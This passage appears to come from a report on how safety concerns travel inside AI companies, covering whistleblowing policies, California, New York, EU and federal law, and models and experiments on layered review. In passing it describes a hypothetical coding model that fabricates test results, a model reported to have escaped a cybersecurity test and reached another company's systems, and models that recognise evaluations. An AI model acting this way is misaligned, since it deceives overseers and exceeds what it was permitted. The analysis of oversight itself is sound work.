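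OpenAI prefers that staff raise such concerns in ordinary working discussions, because judging them takes a lot of context. Staff can also go to the Compliance team at any time, either directly or through the Integrity Line, a reporting system that Compliance manages. They can report anonymously through the line, and the team can reply without learning who they are. Compliance then consults subject-matter experts. It may conclude that the right people are already dealing with the matter, or it may take the concern to senior leadership, the SAG or the SSC.

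Compliance tries to establish whether "the right decision makers" had sufficient information, not whether they decided correctly. This is quite a good test for loss and bypass. In the invented example, Compliance would have a reason to compare the tester's report with her lead's summary, and would find that the safety group had never seen the failure rate in long sessions. The test is much less useful to someone who thinks the executive saw everything and chose badly. OpenAI tells staff that disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong, which is fair, but AIWI found no route of appeal for staff who disagree with the outcome.

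OpenAI does not consider this review a formal investigation. When it investigates a report of misconduct, it aims to acknowledge the report within two business days, gathers documents, interviews people and normally gives an update within 30 days. The policy sets no such timetable for safety concerns.

The process for raising a concern can depend on whether the violation was intentional. OpenAI lists noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework as a safety concern, but an intentional violation of its safety policies as misconduct. An employee who discovers that a model went into use without a required Safeguards Report probably can't tell whether somebody forgot the report or decided to skip it, and finding out might take an investigation.

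AIWI had sent OpenAI a critique of the 2024 policy and judged that the new version at least partly addressed eight of its 13 recommendations. AIWI still could not tell how independent Compliance is of the legal department and executives. It also warned that a promise not to retaliate may not be enforceable, since American technology companies usually reserve the right to dismiss staff at will.

### Anthropic's policy on breaches of the RSP

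Anthropic's RSP Noncompliance Reporting and Anti-Retaliation Policy covers only suspected breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) notes that other policies, then unpublished, handled all other misconduct. To report under this policy that someone had softened their finding, a tester at Anthropic would have to argue that the softening breached the RSP.

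Under the version that Anthropic published in December 2025, she could report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside reporting tool, and her report would go to the Responsible Scaling Officer. A report about that officer's own conduct would go to Anthropic's President. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, although the President also belongs to the management whose decision is in question. In a comparison of company policies, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, lists the board as another recipient of anonymous reports and credits Anthropic with prohibiting non-disparagement clauses that could discourage people from raising safety concerns.

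Anthropic revised the policy internally in February 2026 to match version 3 of the RSP, and published the revision in March. The company added reporting channels and a pathway for informal inquiries about possible violations. The pathway may matter more than it sounds. People who notice something odd about a review are often unsure whether it breaks a rule, and they can now ask before filing a report, which usually means accusing somebody.

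Version 3's move away from thresholds may have had the opposite effect, because some concerns that employees could once have reported as noncompliance are now probably just disagreements with management.

### What other companies publish, and what staff know

According to AIWI, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published their whistleblowing policies as of late January 2026. Parts of some of these policies were public. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) records that Alphabet's code of conduct covers Google DeepMind's staff, and that Meta refers to a whistleblowing policy in its code and runs an integrity line.

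Public whistleblowing policies are not necessarily better than private ones. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave Google 4.9, OpenAI 4.8 and Anthropic 4.7, apparently out of ten. Meta received 2.2, xAI 1.0, and the three Chinese developers 0.5 or less. Google scored slightly higher than OpenAI overall, even though it scored 2 for how easily people could find its policy and OpenAI scored 10. These grades predate Anthropic publishing its policy and OpenAI revising its own.

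There seems to be no representative survey of whether AI company staff know about these channels or would trust them. For Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), companies were asked "Does your company have a WB policy & function covering frontier AI-focused staff?" and whether the public could read the policy without logging in. A company could answer yes to both even if its testers had never heard of the policy. AIWI maintains that many AI employees do not know about their employer's policy. This is plausible, but AIWI is a campaigning organisation and "many" is not a measured proportion.

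The policies themselves are less informative than figures on how many reports arrive, how many are anonymous, and how many people later complain of retaliation. None of the major AI companies were publishing such figures when campaigners issued *Call on AI Companies* in 2025, though Anthropic had informally given METR some information about its channel.

Campaigners therefore cite figures from finance. AIWI reports that 75% of successful SEC cases in 2021 involved people who had first reported internally, and that the same was true of 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC documented. The 95% figure alone doesn't show that internal reporting is riskier, because if most people report internally first, most retaliation will fall on them even when internal and external reporting are equally dangerous. The gap between 75% and 95% is some evidence of extra risk, though the two figures describe different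 groups.

### California's law, in force since January 2026

SB 53 took effect at the start of 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*) and gives some employees more protection than others.

California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of SB 53 to a government agency or a superior. Such breaches include a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, a failure to report a critical safety incident on time, and a large developer's failure to follow its own published framework, according to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal think tank LawAI. The last matters most for a review chain, because an employee with reasonable cause to believe that a large developer skipped a step in its published procedure can now go to the Attorney General.

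A smaller group, whom the law calls covered employees, may also report dangers that break no law. The statute, as FindLaw reproduces it, defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The tester would very likely qualify. An engineer who only uses the model and notices the same fault might not, and LawAI expects that courts may have to decide who qualifies.

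The danger has to be specific and substantial, and it has to result from a catastrophic risk. That means a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in one of three ways:

- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- it carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight;
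- it evades the control of its developer or user.

LawAI points out that this excludes any cyberattack that a person directs, however large, so an employee worried about what customers will do with a hacking model has no protection on this ground. Separate harms that add up over months do not count either. A coding model that makes up its test results in a quarter of long sessions would very likely not count, unless the tester could connect the fault to a disaster on that scale.

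Covered employees may take these reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem, a list that does not include journalists.

Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also run an anonymous internal channel. Under section 1107.1 of the state's Labor Code (full text on FindLaw), the company must give the person who reported monthly updates on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. If the hypothetical tester had used such a channel to report a danger the law recognises, the directors would have received her report without depending on her lead's summary, though the section would not require them to act on it.

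AIWI found no commitment to monthly updates or quarterly reports to directors in OpenAI's January policy. The company may provide both anyway, and the law applies regardless, but an employee who has read only the policy would not know to expect them. OpenAI is more generous on access and opens its anonymous line to all personnel.

Retaliation is hard to prove because an employer can nearly always give another reason for a dismissal, as the dispute over a safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026 illustrates. SB 53 makes it easier by shifting the burden of proof. Once an employee shows that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. A court considering a temporary order must also weigh the chilling effect on her colleagues. The fine is at most $10,000 per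 violation, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size, so a lawsuit for damages is the more serious deterrent.

These protections do not cover contractors or the staff of outside evaluation organisations. This is a considerable gap, because AI companies often use contractors to attack their models and test their safety. LawAI also points out that covered employees need only good faith to use the anonymous channel, but need reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. An employee with a sincere but unreasonable concern could therefore use the channel correctly and still have no claim under this section if her identity leaked.

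It isn't always obvious which companies the law covers. It applies to developers that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, or have started such a training run. In January 2026 LawAI named OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known examples. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff written the same week, also lists Google and Anthropic among the companies that Californian and EU rules govern. More developers will have passed the threshold since then, but companies do not always disclose how much computing power they used, and employees may not know the figure for their own employer's model.

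A protected report also needs a recipient who can act on it. According to LawAI, the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken a law, which is the situation the extra protection is meant to cover. Ganz and Koch report in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that the Attorney General's office was hiring an AI expert.

### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act does not protect anyone yet, because it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Reed Smith's *What's new in New York employment law*. Sources disagree on whether it will protect staff who report concerns. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that legislators removed the whistleblower provisions before the bill passed. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*, which covers the changes signed in March 2026,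 lists employee protections. MultiState is probably right, because it describes the specific deletion, while the wiki gives the protections a single line.

LawAI describes New York's general whistleblower law as broader than California's. The New York law covers contractors, and it protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the danger is to only one person and no law has been broken.

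Under Measure 8.1 of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies that sign the code must define who is responsible for severe risks at every level of the organisation, including who owns each risk and which committee or independent body oversees the whole process. They must also assign someone, such as the head of internal audit, to assure the board that the process is adequate. That person could compare what a tester wrote with what the executive read, without waiting for a complaint. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute found provisions for security audits in Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety frameworks, but no mention of any audit function in Meta's or xAI's.

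Under Measure 8.2, people with these responsibilities should also have enough staff, money, computing power and information. Under Measure 8.3, signatories should have a healthy risk culture. Examples include active reporting channels, no retaliation, and regular reminders of the whistleblowing policy. METR (2026) dates the signatories' duties from August 2025 and enforcement from August 2026. Meta did not sign, so it must show by other adequate means that it complies with the underlying law.

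The code gives individual employees no right to sue. Their rights come from the EU's separate whistleblower directive, which covers reports of possible breaches of EU law. The directive protects many people whom California's law does not, including contractors, job applicants, suppliers and shareholders. According to an appendix to OpenAI's policy, it can also protect someone who goes to the press. That person may qualify if an earlier report did not lead to appropriate action in time, if they reasonably believe the danger to the public is imminent or manifest, or if going to an authority would expose them to retaliation or lead to the destruction of evidence.

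### The federal bill

Congress has not passed a whistleblower law for AI companies. Three Republican and three Democratic senators sponsored the Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025. In June 2026 he and Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single objection can stop. That bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

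The bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors nationwide. They could report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of the OpenAI model that broke out of a cybersecurity test this year and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They argue that it is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned a government body. Koch founded AIWI and has campaigned for such laws, but the example is sound, because a likely break-in at another company is serious without necessarily threatening 50 lives or $1 billion.

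The bill would also stop companies from requiring staff to agree in advance to private arbitration, which keeps disputes out of public view. Until it passes, in most states no whistleblower statute clearly covers a contract tester who believes that a model is dangerous but lawful.

State protections are not entirely secure either. Saxena (2026) reported in September, in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that a House package would have placed the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. It would have left in place state rules on how people and companies use AI.

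### Confidentiality and outside disclosure

AI companies have good reasons to keep some of this information confidential. A safety report may contain a working jailbreak or the steps by which a model helped with a pathogen, and publishing it could cause the harm it was meant to prevent. Confidentiality can also improve the review itself, because reviewers who expect their objections to appear in a newspaper may soften them, which would leave decision-makers with worse evidence. OpenAI is also right that safety questions require context, since a reporter with one leaked slide might easily mistake an overruled recommendation for a suppressed one.

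But most of this is an argument against publication, and a regulator can read a report without publishing it. OpenAI accepts this, since it lets staff go to any government authority without telling the company first. Staff who want advice first can use Third Opinion, an AIWI service that lets them anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information.

Disclosure to the press is a harder case. OpenAI treats leaks to the media as misconduct, and a company could hardly run a security programme otherwise. But press coverage made OpenAI back down over its exit agreements in 2024. A regulator may also lack the expertise to understand a report or the power to act on it, in which case staff can turn only to the public.

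The EU's approach seems more sensible than SB 53's because it can protect staff who go to the press as a last resort. An OpenAI employee in Dublin who reports a breach of EU law to the authorities, and sees no appropriate action within the legal time limit, may be protected if she then goes to a newspaper. SB 53 would not protect a colleague in San Francisco who went to the newspaper after reporting a catastrophic risk to the Attorney General and hearing nothing back.

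## Theory: when extra layers of review catch errors and when they lose information

Staff need ways around the review chain because a concern may never reach the top through it. Each extra level gives someone another chance to catch a mistake, but it also adds a handover where evidence can be lost. Economists have modelled both effects since the 1980s, usually for companies choosing investment projects. Nobody has measured how often reviewers at AI companies make mistakes, so the percentages for AI reviews in the examples below are illustrative. The models are still useful for working out what must be true of the reviewers for another level to be worth adding.

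### Hierarchies and polyarchies

The economists Raaj Kumar Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared two kinds of organisation in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986). In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it. In a polyarchy, one approval is enough. Either can mistakenly approve a bad project or reject a good one.

Suppose that four reviewers judge each AI model independently, and that each reviewer passes an unsafe model 30% of the time and a safe one 90% of the time. In a hierarchy, where all four must approve, the company would release only 0.8% of its unsafe models (0.3⁴) but would also reject 34% of its safe ones. In a polyarchy, where one approval is enough, the same reviewers would pass almost every safe model but also 76% of the unsafe ones.

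A committee can set its threshold anywhere between these extremes. If three of the four approvals are enough, the company releases 95% of safe models and 8% of unsafe ones. Whether that is better than unanimity depends on how much worse it is to release an unsafe model than to hold back a safe one.

Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, derived a formula for the best number of levels in a hierarchy. Let p₁ be the chance that one reviewer passes a safe model and p₂ the chance that one passes an unsafe model. Let β be the expected loss from unsafe models divided by the expected gain from safe ones, if the company released everything without review. Leaving aside the cost of the reviews, the best number of levels is:

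n = ln(β × ln p₂ / ln p₁) / ln(p₁ / p₂)

With the 90% and 30% reviewers, this comes to about two levels when β is 1, four when it is 10 and six when it is 100, so high stakes can justify quite a long chain. For example, β would be 10 if one model in ten were unsafe and releasing an unsafe model did 90 times as much harm as releasing a safe one did good.

Because reviews take resources, the best chain has fewer levels than it otherwise would. A hierarchy also takes the longest to decide, because its levels work one after another, while committee members can work at the same time. Sah and Stiglitz point out that delay is especially harmful when a competitor might act first.

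The 0.8% figure applies only if every level has a veto. A refusal from an advisory body such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group helps only if it changes the CEO's mind. A company could also ask one reviewer after another until somebody agrees. It would then be a polyarchy in practice, even if its organisation chart showed a hierarchy, and would release 76% of unsafe models.

### Why reviewers are rarely independent

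Now suppose that half the time all four reviewers rely on the same report, so they are all right or all wrong together. In those cases four reviewers are no better than one, and they pass 30% of unsafe models. The other half of the time they pass 0.8%, so overall the company releases about 15% of its unsafe models.

Adding more levels of review barely helps. With ten reviewers instead of four, the company would still release 15% of unsafe models, and the share of safe models it releases would fall from 78% to 62%. If it kept four reviewers but had them share a report only a quarter of the time, it would release 8% of unsafe models. The company would therefore do more good by spending money on a separate set of tests than on six more reviewers.

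Engineers call this common-cause or common-mode error. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) gives several examples from aviation, where designers rely on backups for safety. In 1982 a Boeing 747 temporarily lost all four engines after flying through volcanic ash. The industry had thought losing all four so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault. In another case, all three engines of a Lockheed L-1011 were at risk because the same maintenance staff had refitted the oil lines on each without sealing rings.

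Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview had a similar weakness, because research leadership relied on a recommendation based largely on the tests that had missed the worst behaviour. Another executive reading the same recommendation would have added little. A second team with its own tests might have added more, but Downer warns against expecting too much. In experiments, backups with different designs were safer than identical ones, but less safe than truly independent ones would have been. Two teams of AI testers may have learned the same methods, and a model that recognises one team's tests may also recognise the other's.

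A shared incentive can also bias reviewers in the same direction, even when they have seen different evidence. If they all own shares in the company and expect a launch to raise the price, they may all lean toward approving it. Bénabou's *Groupthink* models people who prefer not to think about bad prospects, and finds that denial spreads when it harms others. If my colleagues' denial makes the company's future worse, the truth becomes more unpleasant for me to face, so I have more reason to deny it too.

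Finally, reviewers rely on one another. After the attacks of September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that extra guards could make a site less secure. Besides common-mode error, he warned of social shirking, in which people make less effort because they count on their colleagues, and overcompensation, in which people take bigger risks because they feel protected. A product team might similarly submit a half-tested model because it knows three more levels of review will follow.

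The harm from adding layers depends on how much each one weakens the others. In one of Sagan's illustrations, a lone guard is 75% effective and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness, so six guards are useless. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that there were no public data on the size of the effect and that milder assumptions give a very different answer.

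The same is true of AI reviewers. In the earlier example, one reviewer catches 70% of unsafe models and lets through 30%. If each additional reviewer lowers everyone's catch rate by 15 percentage points, four reviewers let through 32%, slightly more than one reviewer does. If each additional reviewer instead lowers everyone's rate by 15% of its current value, four let through 11%. If the reduction is 5% of the current value, they let through less than 3%.

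Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* (2008) simulated a simple security system and found support for two of Sagan's three arguments, including the one about common-mode error. A simulation still depends on its assumptions, and Bunn's suggestion to collect real data through mock attacks seems more promising. An AI company could do something similar by planting known faults in a few test reports and counting how many levels of review catch each one.

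### Following the concern upwards

Several independent checks are safer than one because only one reviewer has to notice the problem, but a concern sent up a chain reaches the top only if everyone along the way passes it on. Suppose a tester's concern goes to a team lead, then to the safety group and then to the executive, and each handover has a 0.7 probability of preserving it. The concern reaches the executive 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), and a fourth handover would reduce this to 24%.

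If the tester also had an independent direct line to the executive that worked half the time, the chance that the executive hears the concern would rise from 34% to 67%. The direct line is less reliable than any single handover, but it helps because the concern is now lost only if both routes fail.

This calculation assumes that the handovers fail independently. If they tend to succeed or fail together, perhaps because all the managers share a view of what matters, more concerns get through the ordinary route, up to a maximum of 70%. A shared view makes managers worse as independent checks but can make them better at passing on concerns they all consider important. But if the direct line fails in the same cases as the ordinary route, perhaps because testers are too afraid of their managers to use either, the combined figure could be as low as 50%.

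The calculation also assumes, less realistically, that a concern arrives either intact or not at all. In the invented case of the coding model, the tester's finding of 25% false reports in long sessions reached the executive as a 3% rate. That may be worse than no report, because an executive who has heard nothing might still ask about long sessions, while one who has read "3%, fix in progress" thinks she knows the answer.

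### Who really decides

A concern that reaches the executive still has to affect her decision. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In its model, a subordinate investigates several projects and recommends one. His boss may investigate too, but this takes effort. If she learns enough, she chooses the project she prefers. Otherwise she approves the subordinate's recommendation, because she expects it to turn out better than her own guess. An executive who has time to investigate only one recommendation in five therefore gives real authority over the other four to the people who wrote them.

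Overload and urgency both make rubber-stamping more likely. Aghion and Tirole observe that company directors who wait for the documents before getting involved usually have to rubber-stamp them. A board committee with a veto over AI releases would be in the same position if it first heard of a model a day before launch.

The effect of sharing a check among several people is less clear. Each gets only part of the benefit of a thorough check and may hope that somebody else will do it. But several checkers can still find out more than one checker would if the work gets much harder the more of it one person does. This is a reason to give reviewers of an AI model different subjects, such as biology or hacking, instead of asking all of them to read everything.

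A boss who has the power to overrule her subordinates can also hear less from them. Suppose the team lead cares mainly about the launch date. He has a reason to keep the finding about long sessions from the executive, because she may delay the launch if she learns of it and will probably let it go ahead on time if she doesn't. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate whose interests differ sharply from his boss's tells her less when she has formal authority than when he does. When their interests are close enough, her authority may encourage him to tell her more. Adding a veto at the top of a chain could therefore backfire if the people below mostly want to launch.

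Subordinates who are often overruled also put less work into finding things out, because they expect the boss to ignore their advice. Aghion and Tirole limit this argument to cases in which nobody knows the right answer beforehand. When everyone already knows what counts as wrong, as with embezzlement, closer supervision improves behaviour. An executive who keeps rejecting the safety group's judgement might therefore discourage its research, but an auditor who checks whether a required safety report exists is unlikely to do so.

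One detail of the model supports the use of safety cases. If a boss can't judge the options herself but knows that some would do real damage, she can refuse to approve anything until the subordinate gives her evidence that rules those out. This works only with what economists call hard information, meaning information she can verify once she has it. A log of test sessions is fairly hard information. The staff impressions that Anthropic partly relied on for Mythos Preview are much softer, and an executive who demands evidence may receive only more impressions.

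### Biased senders

The executive can lose information even if the team lead doesn't lie. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a better-informed sender who reports to a receiver, whose decision affects them both. Their interests overlap but are not the same, so the sender reports only the broad category his information falls into, even if he knows the exact value.

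For example, suppose the danger from a model lies on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The executive wants precautions that match the danger. The lead wants them 0.1 lower, because he also cares about the launch date. Each of them dislikes a gap between the precautions taken and the ones they want in proportion to the square of that gap. If the executive believed the exact numbers the lead reported, he would report 0.1 less than the true danger. She knows this and would add the 0.1 back, so he would subtract more, and she could no longer learn the danger from his exact numbers.

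The lead's reports are reduced to two categories, "acceptable" for any danger up to 0.7 and "serious" for anything above it. The executive assumes a danger of 0.35, the average of the lower range, when she hears "acceptable", and 0.85 when she hears "serious". At a danger of 0.7, the lead would like precautions of 0.6, which is equally far from 0.35 and 0.85, so he gains nothing by using the wrong word. The executive's estimates are right on average, but she cannot tell a danger of 0.05 from one of 0.69.

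If the gap between the sender's and receiver's wishes were 0.02, the sender could credibly use up to five categories. At 0.25 or more, nothing the sender said would tell the receiver anything. Kono and Kandori's *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (2021) corrected parts of the proof of the underlying theorem and confirmed the result.

Asking a biased lead to use a more detailed rating scale would therefore achieve little. The company would do better to narrow the gap between his interests and its own, for instance by not tying his bonus to the launch date. Requiring him to attach the tester's logs would also work better, since the result concerns claims that the receiver cannot check. Later levels of review can't restore the lost detail unless somebody goes back to the original evidence.

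A safety group that has no stake in the launch may also slant its advice. Che, Dessein and Kartik (2013), in *Pandering to Persuade*, consider an adviser who shares the decision-maker's view of the projects but gives no weight to the value to her of rejecting them all. He may recommend a project that looks good on paper even when both would be better off with another. For example, a safety group might propose a familiar filter instead of a more effective but unusual safeguard, because it expects the executive to reject anything hard to explain.

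### "Yes men"

Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed how a company that rewards hard work can lead employees to agree with their boss. Robin Hanson explains the mechanism in *Why Yes Men*, on the blog Overcoming Bias. A boss pays an employee to estimate a number, and the harder he works, the more accurate his estimate. She has only a rougher estimate of her own, so if nobody will ever learn the true number, she can judge his work only by comparing his estimate with hers. An employee who knows this has a reason to move his estimate towards what he thinks she believes.

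Suppose a tester finds a fault in 10% of sessions and knows that an executive expects it in 2%. If the executive judges testers by whether their results look sensible to her, the tester may look for reasons to exclude the worst sessions and report 5%. The executive then treats the report as partial confirmation of her view, even though that view partly shaped the figure. If four levels of review each adjust their results this way, together they supply much less evidence than four independent judgements.

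Competition can make matters worse. Nyman and Cummins, in *Yes Men in Tournaments*, found that employees competing against each other may agree too much with preconceived ideas. Prendergast suggested that a company may do better to give up performance pay so that staff have less reason to be dishonest. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, replied that a well-designed contract can secure both effort and honesty. A company would have to recognise the problem before it could design pay around it.

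Testers have less reason to echo their boss's opinion when the company will later learn who was right. If engineers use a coding model for a month, the company will learn how often the model makes false reports and can reward the tester who was right. The pressure to agree should be stronger for catastrophic risks. A tester who puts the chance of a disaster at one in a thousand will almost never see an event that proves her right or wrong, so her boss's opinion may be the only standard for judging her report. As a simple precaution, executives can keep their expectations to themselves until the testers have reported.

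These models establish only that people have reasons to shade their reports. Experimenters have tested separately whether people actually withhold bad news.

### The cost of false alarms

Real concerns are uncertain and many turn out to be mistaken, although the discussion so far has assumed one that is true, important and should be passed on. A team lead who drops a concern may be doing the job well, since an executive who received three pages from every tester would have no time to read them.

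Suppose that testers raise 100 concerns, of which 10 are real. As before, each of the three handovers keeps a real concern with probability 0.7. Managers are better than chance at spotting mistakes, so each handover keeps a false alarm with probability only 0.3. The direct line works half the time, for real concerns and false alarms alike. In a third arrangement, an independent expert screens what comes through the direct line and passes on 90% of the real concerns and 20% of the false alarms.

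| Route to the executive | Real concerns that arrive, out of 10 | False alarms that arrive, out of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Three handovers | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Three handovers and a direct line | 6.7 | 46.2 |
| Three handovers and a screened direct line | 6.4 | 11.2 |

Without the direct line, the executive hears about six concerns, and more than half of them are real. With an unscreened line, she hears about 53, and one in eight is real. Each additional real concern comes with about 13 additional false alarms. Reviewing them is worth her time if acting on the real concern might prevent thousands of deaths, but not if it is about badly formatted code.

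An executive's attention is limited, so false alarms may crowd out real concerns. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an overloaded boss approves whatever is in front of her. Downer describes a pilot who shut down the wrong engine at Kegworth, England, in 1989. The pilot had disregarded vibration gauges that would have revealed the mistake, because such gauges had a reputation for being unreliable. An executive who has dismissed forty false alarms may dismiss the next warning too, a habit close to what Diane Vaughan calls normalization of deviance. An executive who acts on every alarm can also do harm. Downer cites Sagan's finding that false signals from American missile-warning systems nearly started nuclear wars.

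Acting on a false alarm about an AI model usually does less harm than missing a real danger. A company that wrongly holds back a safe model can test it again and release it a few weeks later, having lost some revenue and perhaps its lead over a competitor. But it may be unable to undo the release of a dangerous model. This difference justifies hearing a fair number of mistaken concerns, though not an unlimited number.

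The screened line looks best in this example because it delivers nearly all the real concerns that the open line does and removes about three-quarters of the false alarms. OpenAI's Compliance team has roughly the screener's role. But the benefit depends on the screener's independence. If the screener relies on the team lead's account of the finding, or reports to the executive who wants the launch, the direct line will tend to fail in the same cases as the ordinary route.

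## Experiments on checking, signing and reporting bad news

How well layered review works depends on how often reviewers catch mistakes and how often people pass on concerns. Psychologists and medical researchers have studied both, mostly with students, nurses and doctors. None of the experiments below took place at an AI company.

### Passing on bad news

In 1970, Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named the reluctance to pass on unwelcome news the MUM effect, from "keeping mum about undesirable messages". In their experiment, participants had to tell another person about a phone call that brought either good or bad news. They tended to say so when the news was good, but were more likely to mention only the call when it was bad. According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, Rosen and Tesser wanted to rule out other reasons for keeping quiet, such as the recipient's past behaviour towards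 the messenger or an obvious reward or punishment.

The message "You had a phone call" is true but leaves out the important part, much like the hypothetical team lead's statement about a 3% failure rate. People apparently leave out such information even when their jobs don't depend on what they report.

Later experiments mostly found the same effect. Dibble and Levine (2010) call it robust in *Breaking Good and Bad News*, which used made-up test results and 114 participants. For *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* (1979), researchers left postcards, as if lost, on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. Each card carried good or bad news that was either important or trivial. Finders sent on more of the cards with good news, but only when the news was important, and not in Madrid. If the same pattern holds at work, people will be most reluctant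 to report bad news when it is important.

Changing how people communicate may not make them much more willing to report bad news. *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, a 2017 experiment with 309 people, compared news given face to face, by text message and by email. Messengers were more reluctant in all three cases when the news was bad. A private fear of distressing the recipient seemed to explain their reluctance better than concern about how they would look. An anonymous reporting line protects a tester from punishment, but she may still not want to tell a colleague that a year of his work has failed.

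The strength of the effect among AI testers is unknown. Finding faults is their job, which should make reporting them easier than delivering bad news to a stranger, but they also have careers to protect. These experiments involve a single messenger, so they can't show how much of a warning remains after it passes through three managers.

### Near misses

An executive can also hear a concern in full and still not worry, because nothing went wrong last time. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, define near misses as events in which chance helped to avert a failure. They asked people to rate a manager whose decision had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. People rated the manager who had a near miss much like the one who succeeded, and rated the one who failed lower.

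In another experiment, Dillon and Tinsley gave all participants the same data on failures and gave some an extra paragraph about near misses. Those who read the extra paragraph made riskier choices. The researchers later found a similar effect outside the laboratory. Occupational Health & Safety's *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (2011) reports that both risk professionals and members of the public took fewer precautions after a near miss with a flood or hurricane. In one example of a near miss, a house survived because of where the trees happened to stand.

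It can be reasonable to feel safer after a near miss. If nobody knows how dangerous something is, each occasion that ends without harm is some evidence that it is less dangerous than feared. Dillon and Tinsley's participants had data on the risk, so the lucky outcomes should have changed their minds very little. Staff at an AI company rarely have such data, so they could reasonably learn something from a month of internal use without problems. But they would learn much less from an incident that ended well only because an engineer happened to be watching.

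How people describe a near miss seems to affect how they respond to it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people became complacent when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, but more cautious when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. Suppose a model breaks out of a test computer and does no damage. "Contained, no harm" and "stopped because someone was working late" might both be accurate, but a safety group would probably give the second more attention. NASA's shuttle managers faced a similar choice about how to interpret flights that had returned safely with damage.

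### Where to put the signature

Shu, Mazar and colleagues (2012) claimed in *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient and Decreases Dishonest Self-reports* that people cheat less if they sign a declaration of honesty before filling in a form instead of afterwards. Signing first was supposed to make people think about ethics while they could still decide what to write.

The paper had two laboratory experiments, with 101 and 60 participants. People did a task, then reported their earnings and travel expenses on a form like a tax return, and the researchers paid them what they claimed. Those who signed at the top of the form claimed less. In the paper's field experiment, 13,488 car insurance customers reported their odometer readings. Customers who signed first reported driving about 2,400 more miles, or 10% more, which looked like greater honesty because drivers usually have a reason to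 understate their mileage.

Governments had put time and money into applying the idea that signing at the beginning reduces dishonesty. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reported six new studies with 5,794 participants. The last study, which all the original researchers joined, repeated the first laboratory experiment with 1,235 people and found no effect on how many people cheated or how much they claimed. The other five studies used dice and word puzzles, online and in person, and also found no effect.

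Kristal and colleagues also re-examined the insurance data and found that, before the experiment began, the average odometer reading was about 15,000 miles higher in one group than in the other. Randomly assigning thousands of customers should not produce such a gap. The journal retracted the 2012 paper on 13 September 2021, according to Mazar (2023), who co-wrote it. By then, outside researchers had published evidence that someone had fabricated the odometer data.

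This is good evidence against moving the signature box, but it is little help in deciding whether AI companies should ask people to sign at all. Kristal and colleagues declined to conclude anything about signing versus not signing. Two of the comparisons they had seen showed no difference between signing at the bottom and not signing, but in an unpublished experiment by the original team, people who signed first cheated less than people who didn't sign.

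None of these experiments tested accountability by name either. Participants vouched for their own figures to claim a few dollars, whereas an executive who signs off on a model vouches for other people's work, and an investigator may read her signature years later. That prospect might make her ask for the tester's logs, or it might make her prefer a vague summary because signing one would be easier to defend. We can't tell from these studies which is more likely.

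### Checklists in operating theatres

The World Health Organization's 19-item surgical checklist resembles a release review, and researchers can measure its effect on deaths. Some items are facts to confirm, such as the patient's identity, and others require the team to talk to each other.

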